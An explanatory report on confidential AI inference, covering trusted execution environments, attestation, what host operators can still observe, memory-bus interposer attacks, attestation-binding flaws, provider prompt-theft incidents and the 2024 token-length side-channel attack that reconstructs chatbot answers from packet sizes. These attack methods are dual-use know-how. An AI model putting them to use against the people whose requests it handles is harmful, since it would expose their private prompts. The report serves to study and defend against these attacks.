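# What trusted execution environments protect in AI inference, and what the host operator can still see

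## Who handles a confidential AI request, and what content and metadata mean

Most people who use a large language model send their prompts over the internet to somebody else's server in a data centre, which runs the model and sends back the answer. Ordinary web encryption protects both messages on the way but ends at the service, because the model has to compute on the actual text. *Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025), a design guide for services that try to protect the text during computation too, starts from the fact that the computation needs full access to the prompt, the answer and the model's weights (the numbers that training produced). In the usual arrangement, whoever administers the server can therefore read the prompt and the answer.

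Some cryptographic methods can compute on data that stays encrypted throughout. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) puts the overhead of these methods at two to four orders of magnitude, which makes them too slow for a live conversation with a model that has billions of parameters.

Confidential computing allows the text to be readable only inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose memory and code the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The processor encrypts the area's memory and blocks access from everything outside it, including the operating system that runs the rest of the machine. A confidential virtual machine is a virtual machine (a software computer with its own operating system) that runs inside a TEE. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP both provide confidential virtual machines. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*,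 written for customers of the AI company's encrypted service, explains that programs run normally inside them. Language models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), so NVIDIA's recent GPUs add a confidential mode that extends the TEE to the GPU and encrypts its traffic with the CPU.

A remote user cannot inspect the server, so the hardware provides attestation, a signed report of which code and firmware the TEE is running. The user's device checks this report before sending anything.

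Apple already runs a service of this kind for its phones and computers. *OTRO* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites Meta's, which summarises WhatsApp messages without showing them to the cloud provider or to Meta. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference. The owner of the machines still delivers the encrypted messages, gives the virtual machine its processor time and powers the chips, so it learns something about each request.

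### The parties

The **user** is the person or company whose device encrypts the prompt and decrypts the answer. A **network observer**, such as an internet provider, sits between that device and the data centre and can record encrypted packets but has no access to the server. The **gateway** is a front end that authenticates, routes and meters requests before they reach the model, and it handles whatever travels outside the encryption. Sometimes a reseller runs the gateway. Miller gives the example of Venice, which passes encrypted prompts on to other companies' protected machines.

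The **service provider** runs the AI service inside the TEE. The **host operator** controls the physical server and the software beneath the confidential virtual machine, most importantly the hypervisor, which divides the server among several virtual machines. A **co-tenant** is another customer whose program runs on the same server.

Two other parties matter less for what follows. The model owner supplies the weights and may want them hidden from everyone else. All the other parties have to trust the chip makers. In *Mind the Trust Gap*, Biderman, Narayan and Ré describe a prototype they built of a confidential chat service. They do not trust the cloud provider or the data centre's operators, but they openly rely on NVIDIA and AMD.

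Forough and colleagues treat co-tenants and infrastructure operators as separate adversaries. A co-tenant can only run its own program and watch how the shared hardware responds, while the host operator can pause the confidential virtual machine, interrupt it, move its memory around and log every packet. Cohere gives each customer of its encrypted service dedicated hardware, which removes the co-tenant but doesn't reduce what the host operator can do.

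*Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, the Linux kernel's account of the threat by Reshetova and Bilbao, says that a host outside the trusted area is not necessarily malicious. The host's software is large, and an intruder who takes it over gains its powers.

One company often fills several of these roles. A cloud company that sells ready-made inference, as Amazon does with Bedrock, is both service provider and host operator. If it only rents out machines, its customer is the service provider. Apple launched Private Cloud Compute in 2024 on its own chips in its own data centres, so it filled both roles. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes new workloads on Google Cloud machines with NVIDIA GPUs. For these workloads, Google owns the data centre, while Apple still controls the software that its devices will accept.

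When one company runs both the gateway and the host, it can combine the records from each. A gateway operator may know which account sent a request, and a host operator knows when a particular machine was busy. Apple's design makes such matching harder by sending requests through a relay run by another company. The relay's operator can see the user's internet address but cannot decrypt the request, and Apple's machines receive the request without the address. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) points out that this works only as long as Apple and the relay's operator do not swap address information.

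### One request from start to finish

Suppose a user pastes in a letter from a hospital and asks what it means. The prompt is 6,000 bytes long, or about 1,500 tokens. A token is the unit of text a language model reads and writes, often a word or part of one. The answer is 400 tokens long. Its first token arrives 0.3 seconds after the request does, and the rest follow at 20-millisecond intervals. These are round numbers for illustration, but the pace is realistic. Lee and colleagues describe answers emerging at one token every tens of milliseconds.

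**Encryption.** The user's device and the TEE first agree on a fresh key, and the device checks the attestation report. In Biderman and colleagues' prototype, this check took two to six seconds and ran once per chat, so the 0.3 seconds does not include it. The device then encrypts the prompt. This hides the letter's words, but its approximate length stays visible unless someone adds dummy data.

The request's packets cross the network, pass through a gateway if there is one, and reach the physical server. Dittmar and colleagues explain that in Apple's system, the device attaches an unencrypted one-time token (an access pass, not a token of text). The gateway checks the pass, and only the machine behind it can decrypt the request. The host operator's software hands the packets to the confidential virtual machine, which decrypts them.

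Who can read a prompt depends on where it is decrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a simpler arrangement in which the service provider decrypts the prompt on arrival and then forwards it to the TEE. This may still protect the weights, but the provider can read the prompt.

**Tokenization.** A program called the tokenizer, usually running on the CPU, turns the text into tokens. The common kind splits each word into characters, then joins neighbouring pieces according to a fixed table of merges until no more merges apply. In an example from Lee and colleagues, the letters "BPE" become two tokens, "B" (with the space before it) and "PE". Each merge requires a table lookup, so the memory locations the tokenizer accesses depend on the words in the prompt. Lee and colleagues report that tokenization takes 3–10% of the time to first token without special protection, which would be 9 to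 30 milliseconds for the hospital letter.

During **prefill**, the GPU processes the whole 1,500-token prompt and stores intermediate values that it will need for the answer. This phase ends when the GPU produces the first token of the answer. Other things being equal, a longer prompt means a longer wait for that token.

During **decode**, the model generates the remaining 399 tokens one at a time, because it needs each token to compute the next. This takes 399 × 0.02 = 7.98 seconds, which brings the total to 8.28 seconds when added to the first 0.3 seconds. At a steady pace, the duration of decode indicates how long the answer is.

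**Streaming.** Most chat services send a reply while the model is still generating it. Software in the TEE turns each token back into text, encrypts it and sends it, either alone or in a small batch. If every token is sent alone, the hospital letter produces 400 small encrypted messages.

**Billing.** Whoever bills for the request counts its 1,500 input tokens and 400 output tokens. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a proposal for letting customers verify the inference they buy, lists what commercial interfaces already report with an answer: token counts, how much of the prompt the service had stored from earlier requests, and why the answer ended. The counts include reasoning tokens, which some models produce before the visible answer, so they reveal the length of text that even the customer never sees. The hospital letter example assumes no reasoning tokens.

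### Content, metadata and side channels

*Content* is the prompt, the answer, the model's intermediate values and the weights. *Metadata* are facts about a request that someone can see without decrypting it, such as its size, time and sender. A *side channel* is an unintended physical or timing effect of a computation that lets an observer infer the data.

Content and metadata, as defined above, differ in whether the encryption covers them, not in how sensitive they are. Metadata can reveal a conversation's topic, which is part of its content. *Whisper Leak* (2025) reports classifiers that used only metadata, namely the sizes and timings of encrypted packets, to pick out conversations on a chosen topic from background traffic, with near-perfect scores for many models.

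A "side channel" is a route by which the host operator can learn a fact, and the operator can learn the same fact through more than one. For example, it might work out the length of the hospital letter from the packets or, more roughly, from how long the GPU stays busy during prefill.

The host operator has to see some things to do its job, and it can find out others by measuring. Reshetova and Bilbao list resources that stay under the host's full control, including processor time, memory and network bandwidth. They also list explicit interfaces between the host and the confidential virtual machine, such as shared memory pages and interrupts. To deliver packets, schedule the virtual machine and allocate its memory, the operator must know how large the packets are, when they arrive, when the machine runs and how much memory it gets. For the hospital letter, even without taking measurements,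 the operator sees about 6,000 bytes arrive at a certain moment and encrypted replies go out for about the next eight seconds.

The host operator can also measure hardware that it shares with the protected program, such as the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that programs compete for. An attacker can fill part of the cache, wait, and check which entries the victim's program has pushed out. This reveals which region of memory the victim touched, but not what was in it. Luo and Gao (2026), in their paper on *obliv-clang*, a tool for checking programs against such attacks, also list page tables and branch predictors as sources of such leaks.

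Page tables, which record where each block of memory is, are part of the host's ordinary memory management. Lee and colleagues also count them among an attacker's tools, because a host operator can deliberately make a block unavailable and detect when the virtual machine tries to access it. The host operator needs to control memory allocation, but it doesn't need to use that control thousands of times a second to trace a tokenizer.

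The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. A service can obscure necessary facts by sending dummy data, which uses more bandwidth, or by adding a short delay. It can sometimes close a side channel completely by changing the code or hardware so that the measurable effect no longer depends on the data.

Product documents tend to exclude side channels and traffic patterns from their guarantees. Cohere's *Security Model* lists both as remaining risks, and NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* says explicitly that its design does not protect against side channels. Research papers do much the same. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026), which presents a confidential-inference design, excludes them "following standard CVM [confidential virtual machine] practice". These documents are open about the limits, but a claim like "the operator cannot read your prompt" covers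 direct reading of memory and may cover nothing else.

### The leakage function

Cryptographers define what a system reveals more strictly, using a *leakage function* that lists the facts an adversary is permitted to learn. They then claim that everything the adversary sees could be reproduced from that list alone.

Let x be a request, View(x) everything the host operator observes while the machine serves it, and L(x) the permitted facts. For the hospital letter, L(x) might be "6,000 bytes in, at 14:02:07; 400 tokens out". The claim is that there exists a simulator, a program that gets L(x) and never sees the letter, whose made-up record no efficient test can tell from the real one. In symbols, for every such test D,

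|Pr(D(L(x), View(x)) = 1) − Pr(D(L(x), Sim(L(x))) = 1)| < ε,

where ε is too small to matter. If the claim holds, the real record contains nothing about the letter beyond what the list already gave away, since a forger with the list could have written an equally convincing one. Luo and Gao state the security of their programs in this form, with the program's public values in the place of L(x).

Equivalently, any two prompts with the same permitted facts must leave records that nobody can tell apart. *DOVE* (2021), an earlier system for protecting data analysis inside a TEE, defines security this way for any pair of datasets. Lee and colleagues prove a similar result for their protected tokenizer, showing that an observer of the memory addresses cannot distinguish two runs that make the same number of table lookups. An ordinary tokenizer fails this test because the addresses it accesses vary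 with the words. No forger could produce a convincing record without knowing the words, and an accurate L(x) would have to include most of the prompt.

Such a claim can fall short in two ways. First, View(x) can leave out something the host can observe. Luo and Gao model timing and access patterns, but exclude power consumption, electromagnetic emissions and speculative execution (work a processor does in advance on a guess). Lee and colleagues' proof covers memory addresses, but leaves processing time and prompt length visible. Both theorems can be true even if the host operator learns something by measuring power consumption.

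The other problem is that the list itself can permit too much, because the mathematics doesn't establish that a permitted fact is harmless. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) gives the example of a task that finds what two parties' private inputs have in common. A longer answer means a larger overlap, and the overlap was supposed to be private. The design therefore has the model always decode a fixed number of tokens, with padding after the real answer, so the length no longer needs to be on the list. The length of the answer probably tells the host operator very little in the case of the hospital letter, but it tells them nearly everything if the answer is either "no" or a page of instructions.

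Published leakage functions for AI inference often describe what someone other than the host operator can learn. *FuseFSS* (2026) gives one for cryptographic inference, where the permitted facts describe the publicly known shape of the computation. *FlashProve-Next* gives one for commercial interfaces and deliberately excludes which machine served a request and which requests that machine processed together. That exclusion makes sense for a list of what customers may learn, but the same list would be false for the host operator, which knows which machine it sent the packets to.

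### Two hard cases: refusals and the choice of model

When a model declines a request, the refusal is encrypted like any other answer, so it is content. But a 25-token refusal would finish in 0.78 seconds at the illustrative pace, compared with 8.28 seconds for the full answer. If a filter stops the request before it reaches the model, the GPU may do no work on it. In either case, the host operator could reasonably guess what happened but could not be certain, since many ordinary answers are also short.

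The service can also confirm the guess by accident. *FlashProve-Next* counts refusal codes as part of a service's public policy, and the customer learns of the refusal anyway. But if the same code travels outside the encryption, or the gateway records that a request cost nothing because the service declined it, the refusal becomes metadata. Some designs therefore publish the fact that a model refused, even though it is content, while others leave it open to inference. This fact is unusually revealing for a single bit, because it suggests that the user asked for something the provider forbids.

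A gateway has to know which model a request is for to route it, so Cohere lists "the model being called" among the metadata that stay observable. Encrypting the model's name would not always hide the choice, because if each model has its own virtual machine, the packets' destination reveals it.

Yet the user often chooses a model because of what the prompt is about. If the user sends the hospital letter to a model sold for reading medical records, the host operator learns the letter's subject before any of it is decrypted, whereas sending it to a general-purpose model reveals almost nothing about it. A service could put several models behind one address and keep the user's selection inside the encrypted request. The selection would then no longer be metadata in the sense used here, but the host operator might still work it out from differences in speed or memory use between the models.

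## What the hardware protects, and on what conditions

The host operator cannot read the hospital letter from the server's memory because the processor encrypts that memory and checks every access to it. The hypervisor and the host's operating system never hold the encryption key.

Encryption alone does not stop a host from corrupting a program by overwriting or swapping encrypted memory blocks it cannot read. AMD's original technology, SEV, had this weakness. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) therefore recommends the later SEV-SNP, which also protects the memory's integrity.

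### From the virtual machine to the GPU

The access checks also block the GPU. By default, no device can access the confidential virtual machine's memory, so the virtual machine and the GPU have to set up a protected link before the model can run.

Each GPU has a key fused into the chip that proves it is a genuine NVIDIA product, and it runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. The driver, the program in the virtual machine that controls the GPU, agrees on a session key with this firmware through a Diffie–Hellman exchange. The driver picks a secret number a and sends gᵃ, and the GPU picks a secret number b and sends gᵇ. Each raises the number it received to the power of its own secret, so both arrive at gᵃᵇ. The host carries both messages but cannot compute the key, because working back from gᵃ to a would take far too long in the number system used.

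A dishonest host could try to impersonate each side to the other, sharing one key with the driver and another with the GPU. The fused key prevents this by letting the driver check that a real GPU is at the other end. This check is the GPU's own attestation, and programs can run on the GPU only after it succeeds.

The tokenizer has turned the letter into 1,500 numbers, which the driver can now encrypt and put in the staging buffer. This buffer consists of unprotected memory pages that CPU makers allow a confidential virtual machine to use, and anyone in control of the server can read them. The GPU's copying hardware fetches the encrypted numbers, checks that nobody has altered them and decrypts them into a protected region of GPU memory, where the model works on them. Each token of the answer returns by the same route.

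The encryption method on this route is AES-GCM. It combines the data with a random-looking stream that depends on the session key K and on a 96-bit number called the initialisation vector (IV), which goes up by one with each message. Roughly,

C = P ⊕ F(K, IV),

where P is the data, C is what lands in the staging buffer and ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit. The same token sent twice looks different each time because the IV has changed. If the sender ever repeated an IV under the same key, an observer could combine the two messages, and C₁ ⊕ C₂ = P₁ ⊕ P₂ would cancel out the secret stream. NVIDIA's software can replace the key before the IVs run out.

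AES-GCM also attaches a tag, a short value that only someone with the key can compute. If the host changes one bit of the message, the tag no longer matches and decryption fails. Decryption also fails if the host records a valid message and sends it again later, because the receiver keeps its own count of messages and uses that count as the IV. The host operator can still see how much data passes through the buffer, and when.

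Copying everything through a staging buffer takes time, and newer hardware can avoid it. With two standards, TDISP and IDE, the virtual machine accepts the GPU as a trusted device, the GPU reads the protected memory directly, and the hardware encrypts the connection. The CPU, the GPU and any switch between them must all support this. Blackwell, the newer of the two NVIDIA GPU generations discussed here, supports it, but in August 2025 Nertney and Mandakolathur still described direct access as a future alternative to staging buffers.

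Large models often need several GPUs, which exchange intermediate values over links called NVLink. In the older Hopper generation, NVIDIA's eight-GPU confidential mode encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs but not traffic over NVLink. All eight GPUs belong to one virtual machine, so a co-tenant cannot access the links, but someone who tapped them inside the server could read values computed from the letter. The newer Blackwell generation also encrypts NVLink traffic.

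Servers also have a small management processor, through which technicians can log in even when the main system is off. In confidential mode, NVIDIA's GPUs let this processor read only basic information about the card's health. They also disable the debugging port and the performance counters, which an observer could use to infer what the GPU was doing. When the virtual machine shuts down, the system clears the GPU's state and destroys the keys.

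### What confidential mode costs

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) has the most detailed speed measurements on Blackwell. Asad and Grunseid ran the same models on the same eight-GPU Intel server with the protection on and off. They did not test security, and they both work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this market.

A well-configured service lost about 1–3% of its throughput. With a 229-billion-parameter model, the loss was about 1.5% on four GPUs and 3% on eight. An unmodified version of SGLang, a widely used open-source program for serving models, lost 35–39% on a single GPU. If the slowdown fell evenly across the request, the answer to the hospital letter would finish after about 8.5 seconds instead of 8.28 on the well-configured eight-GPU service, and after about 13 seconds on unmodified SGLang.

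Computation inside the GPU runs as fast in confidential mode as it did before. The delay comes from communication, mainly from the commands the CPU sends to start each piece of GPU work. Each command now travels through an encrypted channel and takes 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45. Asad and Grunseid wrote a small test program that issues 181 of these commands per decode step. Confidential mode increased the time per step from 2,644 to 6,358 microseconds, a factor of 2.4. When they recorded the whole step in advance, so that the CPU no longer had to issue the commands one by one, the slowdown fell to 4%.

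The remedy worked, but the measured delay per command does not account for the whole slowdown. An extra 12.25 microseconds on each of 181 commands adds up to about 2,200 microseconds, or about 60% of the 3,714-microsecond slowdown measured in the test. However, Asad and Grunseid call 12 microseconds a minimum, and they measured about 31 per command with all eight GPUs in use.

With several GPUs, encrypting the NVLink traffic adds overhead that better software cannot remove. It slows requests with long prompts and short answers the most, because communication between GPUs delays prefill more than decode. Training involves more of this traffic and ran 10–13% slower.

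These figures are for staging buffers, not direct access, and exclude the time spent starting the virtual machine and checking attestation. For ordinary inference, though, speed is no longer a strong argument against confidential mode.

### What vendors include and exclude

The table sets out what the protection is meant to cover when the adversary is the host operator.

| Item | Covered? | Explanation |
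|---|---|---|
| Prompt and answer | Yes | Encrypted in CPU memory and on the way to and from the GPU, with access checks at both ends |
| Model weights | Yes | Same protection, provided their owner releases them only to an attested machine |
| Code integrity | Yes | The host cannot alter the running code, and attestation identifies the code that was loaded |
| Basic physical attacks | A stated goal of NVIDIA's | Devices inserted into the server's connections should not leak data or code |
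| Sophisticated physical attacks | No | NVIDIA excludes them |
| Denial of service | No | The operator can always cut the network or the power |
| Microarchitectural side channels | No, for Intel TDX | These include the cache measurements that can reveal a tokenizer's table lookups |

Excluding denial of service from the threat model does little harm to privacy, because an operator who shuts down the machine stops the answer but doesn't gain access to the prompt. Side channels are a greater privacy concern because they can expose content. The line between "basic" and "sophisticated" physical attacks has become hard to draw since 2025.

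### Attacks on the memory bus

An interposer is a small circuit board inserted between two components to monitor or interfere with the signals between them. NVIDIA aims to protect against interposers on PCIe, which links the CPU to the GPU, and on the bus between the CPU and its memory chips. AES-GCM with its message count provides this protection on PCIe. In 2025, researchers attacked the memory bus, where the encryption is weaker.

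Memory encryption has no running count. A server has so much memory that the designers left out "freshness", a guarantee that a block holds the last value written to it. The encrypted form of a block therefore depends only on the key, the location and the value:

C = E(K, location, P).

If the same value is written to the same memory location again, the same ciphertext appears on the bus. When data takes only a few possible values, someone monitoring the bus can gradually build a dictionary that matches ciphertexts to values. An old block also still decrypts correctly, so an attacker who can put it back may get the processor to accept outdated data without knowing the key.

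WireTap, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue, exploited the repetition. Intel says they built such a dictionary against SGX, its older technology for protecting single programs instead of whole virtual machines. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, was an active attack. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the team used a $50 device to redirect protected memory addresses to locations they controlled. The attack worked on both SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP. Intel notes in *TEE.fail* (2025), its notice about the attack that came next, that WireTap and Battering RAM applied only to servers with DDR4, an older type of memory.

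TEE.fail, published in October 2025, extended the listening attack to DDR5, the memory in current servers. According to The Hacker News (2025), the equipment cost under $1,000, and the researchers extracted cryptographic keys from Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP. The attack worked even with AMD's Ciphertext Hiding feature switched on.

An attack called DDRop went further in September 2026 by changing what DDR5 memory held. Its interposer costs under $200 and silently discards selected writes, so the processor keeps using old data. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that researchers read a victim's private memory on an up-to-date TDX system. They also switched a protected virtual machine into debug mode, copied its memory and restored it without leaving a sign. They showed these two results only in TDX's default memory mode.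 On the same system, they also overwrote the record of which software a virtual machine had started with, so that a machine under the attacker's control could pass attestation.

NVIDIA's white paper, last revised in August 2025, says that interposers on memory buses must not leak data or code. TEE.fail and DDRop show that this goal was not met for CPU memory. NVIDIA could perhaps answer that these attacks are "sophisticated" and so fall outside its promise, although a $200 circuit board hardly seems sophisticated. NVIDIA relies on the CPU makers to protect CPU memory, and they do not offer protection against such attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP and that AMD plans no mitigation. Intel also puts such attacks outside the scope of its memory encryption.

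The vendors' position makes sense against most intruders, because remote hackers and co-tenants cannot insert a circuit board. DDRop requires both physical access and control of the server's software. Guards and locked racks are supposed to make that combination rare, but the host operator normally has both. KU Leuven (2025) lists data-centre maintenance staff and large-scale government surveillance as possible ways in, and says that Battering RAM leaves no trace. The claim that an operator "cannot" read a prompt is therefore much stronger for an operator that works only through software than for one prepared to open the server.

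The damage can also spread beyond the machine under attack. A TEE signs its attestation reports with a secret key. SecurityWeek reports that TEE.fail can extract such keys and that an attacker can use them to compromise NVIDIA's confidential mode as well. To verify a Blackwell server, a client needs evidence about the virtual machine, signed by the CPU, and separate evidence about the GPU. An attacker who can forge the CPU's evidence could pair a genuine GPU with an unprotected virtual machine. The GPU would still encrypt its traffic, but the operator could read it in the virtual machine.

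### Whether the client reaches the machine it checked

Attestation protects only clients that check it. The client must verify that the attestation report's signature traces back to the chip maker, and that the report's fingerprint of the loaded software matches the code it expects. If it skips either step, the operator can run an ordinary virtual machine, read everything and return convincing answers.

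The connection must also end in the machine that produced the report. Attested TLS, which adds attestation to ordinary web encryption, is supposed to guarantee this by tying the report to the encrypted connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) summarises research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden that tested seven ways of tying the two together. None prevented an attack in which the client verifies a legitimate server but encrypts its data to a malicious one. The affected systems include Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's service for WhatsApp. One of the flaws has a high severity rating.

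The weakness arises because a report identifies the software, not where it is running. A large service may run the same code on thousands of machines, all with the same fingerprint. An attacker needs a position on the route and a compromised machine to divert the traffic to. A host operator already delivers the packets, and an interposer might be used to compromise a machine. If the two can be combined, a client could lose its privacy through a server kept elsewhere, even if the data centre it meant to reach is well guarded.

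Some developers want attestation to show who physically holds the machine. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, reports that Google Cloud's attestation for both TDX and SEV-SNP carries no real endorsement from Google as operator. A separate project, Proof of Cloud, has witnesses vouch that a machine belongs to a particular cloud. This would make it harder to divert a workload to a machine in an unknown building, but it wouldn't help a client who distrusts the cloud company itself.

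A service can also expose the answer even when it protects the prompt. The TEE encrypts its reply with a key that the user's device supplies. Miller explains that in the format Venice used, this key travelled outside the encryption, in a part of the request that Venice's own server always rewrote. An insider could have substituted another key and read the answers. Four volunteer reviews of the same code since March 2026, including one by Miller, missed the problem before another researcher reported it in November.

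### Whether the attested code can be trusted

A fingerprint identifies the running program but doesn't show whether it is safe. If the published code writes every prompt to a log outside the TEE, the prompts leak even though the attestation is valid. The developers may intend no harm. In November 2026 the Chinese AI company MiniMax said that its security monitoring had extracted web addresses from some customers' requests, stored them in logs and automatically visited some of them. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) notes that this happened even to requests whose senders had asked for no data retention. A TEE would not prevent this if the monitoring were part of the attested code.

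Someone therefore has to read the code. The security firm Trail of Bits reviewed Meta's WhatsApp service, which runs on SEV-SNP and NVIDIA's confidential GPUs. The firm's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) lists 28 issues, eight of them severe enough that attackers could have bypassed the privacy guarantees. Meta has since fixed them. Smaller services have had less scrutiny. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind several of them, a 2025 review of a component called dstack.

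In early November 2026, an intruder broke into one of these services, NEAR AI, through its attested code. The intruder used a flaw in SGLang, which NEAR AI ran inside its TEE. SGLang has an administrative function that can run incoming data as code and should require a password, but Miller found that NEAR AI had never set one. A second flaw, in NEAR AI's own proxy, let an outside request reach SGLang's administrative functions.

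The intruder could then run code on one inference server. NEAR AI concedes in its *Security Incident Report* (2026) that on November 8 the intruder could have watched requests as the server processed them, including those in confidential mode. The company fixed the flaw on all its servers and reported it to the SGLang project. Nothing in its account suggests that the hardware failed. The memory was still encrypted and the host still locked out, but the intruder was inside the area where prompts are readable.

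Public code gave outsiders a chance to catch the problem. The company teemoon, which makes an app for NEAR AI, had been reviewing each release. In August it noted that the administrative functions had no password, and in September it noted that only the proxy protected them. It missed both of the flaws that the attacker later combined.

### The canary campaign of November 2026

The best evidence on how often inference providers leak prompts comes from an experiment that the security company Dragos ran between July and November 2026. Dragos sent AI services about two million prompts, each containing its own web link and fake login credentials. Nobody could learn these without reading the prompt, so any attempt to use them revealed a leak. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that the experiment uncovered three breaches at providers, along with other prompt thefts and cases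 where privacy settings were ignored.

None of the three providers knew that prompts were being stolen until the researchers told them. In the largest breach, someone copied every test request sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October. According to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026), the stolen requests included some that the provider had rejected before any model ran, so the thief was evidently copying traffic where it first arrived. A TEE around the model would not have protected the prompts if the provider decrypted them there.

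Other leaks required no break-in. On one marketplace where individuals sell inference at low prices, sellers collected customers' prompts by switching on logging. One seller quietly added about 1,000 tokens to every prompt. Confidential computing is well suited to preventing both practices, because a client that checks attestation can refuse to use a machine whose code logs or alters its requests.

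OpenRouter, a gateway that passes customers' requests to many providers, removed three of them after the Dragos report. It also withdrew its "zero data retention" label from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one model at one provider). OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) does not name the three providers, but it links to an incident report from Phala, a company that offers only TEE-based inference. OpenRouter had still not named the three by December 1. Miller, citing a social media post, says they were apparently Atlas Cloud, GMI Cloud and Phala. OpenRouter's traffic to Phala, which had been 40 to 75 billion tokens a day, stopped after November 11.

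The details of Phala's breach suggest that the TEE hardware was not at fault. Miller, who links to Phala's detailed report, says that the breached server was running in a developer bypass mode, so the TEE's protection was not properly in use. The attackers got in through a monitoring dashboard outside the TEE. Miller thinks a properly used TEE should have stopped the attack. TEE-based providers are overrepresented among the removals, since they account for one of the three but carry no more than 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic, though three is a very small sample.

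A client that required valid attestation from the server would probably have refused to send its prompt. But a customer using an ordinary gateway sends it a readable prompt and relies on it to choose the provider and make any checks. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had already reported that Phala's production traffic was passing through software left in bypass mode.

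## Message sizes and the length of prompts and answers

Even when the hardware works and the client has checked it, the host operator can measure the size of every encrypted message, because it delivers them all. Ordinary encryption hides the words of a text but not its length.

AES-GCM, the method that protects the link to the GPU, also protects much of the web's traffic. Because it encrypts a message byte by byte, the output has as many bytes as the input, plus the 16-byte tag:

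|C| = |P| + 16.

TLS 1.3, the current version of web encryption, adds six more bytes to each record, so the 6,000-byte hospital letter travels as 6,022 bytes. Some older ciphers round the length up to a multiple of 16 bytes, as *Whisper Leak* explains, but this obscures the length only slightly.

OpenAI and Anthropic give customers some of a model's hidden reasoning as encrypted blocks, which customers can send back in later requests. Cryptography Engineering's *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* observes the same effect in these blocks, which grow when the model thinks harder.

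### From bytes to tokens

The host operator can estimate a prompt's length in tokens by subtracting the fixed wrapping, such as the model's name and settings, from the request's size and dividing the rest by the average number of bytes per token. It can measure the wrapping by sending the service a few prompts of its own. At four bytes per token, the hospital letter comes to 1,500 tokens. *Whisper Leak* uses 4.52 characters per token, an average over two tokenizers, which would give about 1,330.

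The number of bytes per token depends on the model. For example, DeepSeek's tokenizer splits "severability" into two tokens, while GPT's splits it into three (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, *NetEcho*, 2025). It also depends on the language, since Russian letters take two bytes each and most Chinese characters take three. Computer code has its own rate, partly because some tokenizers turn a long run of spaces into a single token.

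Other errors are much larger. A photo of the hospital letter might take up 2 million bytes, which the formula would convert to 500,000 tokens, although a model might represent the picture with about a thousand. If the user's device compressed the typed letter to half its size, the estimate would halve. Hidden system prompts, the instructions that a service provider adds inside the TEE, aren't part of the request, so the model processes more tokens than estimated. But these prompts are often the same for every user, so they don't disguise the length of the user's own text.

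Many chat programs resend the whole conversation with each new message. Suppose the hospital answer is 1,600 bytes long and the user follows up with a 100-byte question, making the second request 7,700 bytes long. An operator who recognises that this request continues the conversation can subtract the 6,000-byte first request and the 1,600-byte answer to find the length of the new question. If the operator mistakes it for a fresh prompt, they will badly overestimate how much the user typed.

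### Total size and the size of each piece

An answer sent all at once reveals only its total size. A streamed answer also reveals the size of every piece.

Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* shows this with a streamed answer about Portugal. The first packet was 95 bytes and carried the token "Port", and the second was 93 bytes and carried "ug". Each packet included 91 bytes of wrapping, and subtracting those gives the token lengths, four and two characters. If the hospital answer streamed in the same way, its 400 packets would total 38,000 bytes, of which 1,600 would be text. The operator would know the exact number of tokens in the answer and the length of each.

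### The token-length attack of 2024

In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) reconstructed sentences from such lists of lengths. At the time, many chat services sent each token as soon as the model produced it. Some resent the whole answer so far with every new token, but an observer could still work out each new token's length from the difference in size between consecutive messages.

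The same list of lengths can fit a huge number of sentences. Weiss and colleagues give the example "She has a ___ and a ___", with a four-letter noun in the first gap and a five-letter noun in the second. At least 880 nouns fit the first gap and at least 905 fit the second, which gives at least 796,400 possible sentences.

They used language models to choose among the possibilities. They first split the list of token lengths into segments at each one-character token, which is almost always punctuation because even the word "a" includes the space before it. They then trained two copies of T5, an older language model, on GPT-4 answers to general questions. One copy reconstructed an answer's first segment, roughly a sentence, from its token lengths. The other reconstructed each later segment from its token lengths and the text recovered for the previous segment.

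On 10,000 test answers, this method recovered the topic of the opening segment in 53% of cases and nearly its exact wording in 27%. It recovered one opening word for word that introduced a list of symptoms of depression in young adults. For whole answers, the figures fell to 38% for topic and 9% for wording. Cloudflare quotes 55% and 29%, slightly higher than the opening-segment figures, from an earlier version that Weiss and colleagues released in March 2024.

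Weiss and colleagues used a survey of 100 people to set the threshold for counting a topic as recovered, and the threshold was generous. One reconstruction passed even though it was about alcohol harming sleep patterns and the original was about alcohol harming liver function. An eavesdropper interested in someone's health would have drawn the wrong conclusion. Cloudflare also points out that an attacker cannot check which reconstructions are right.

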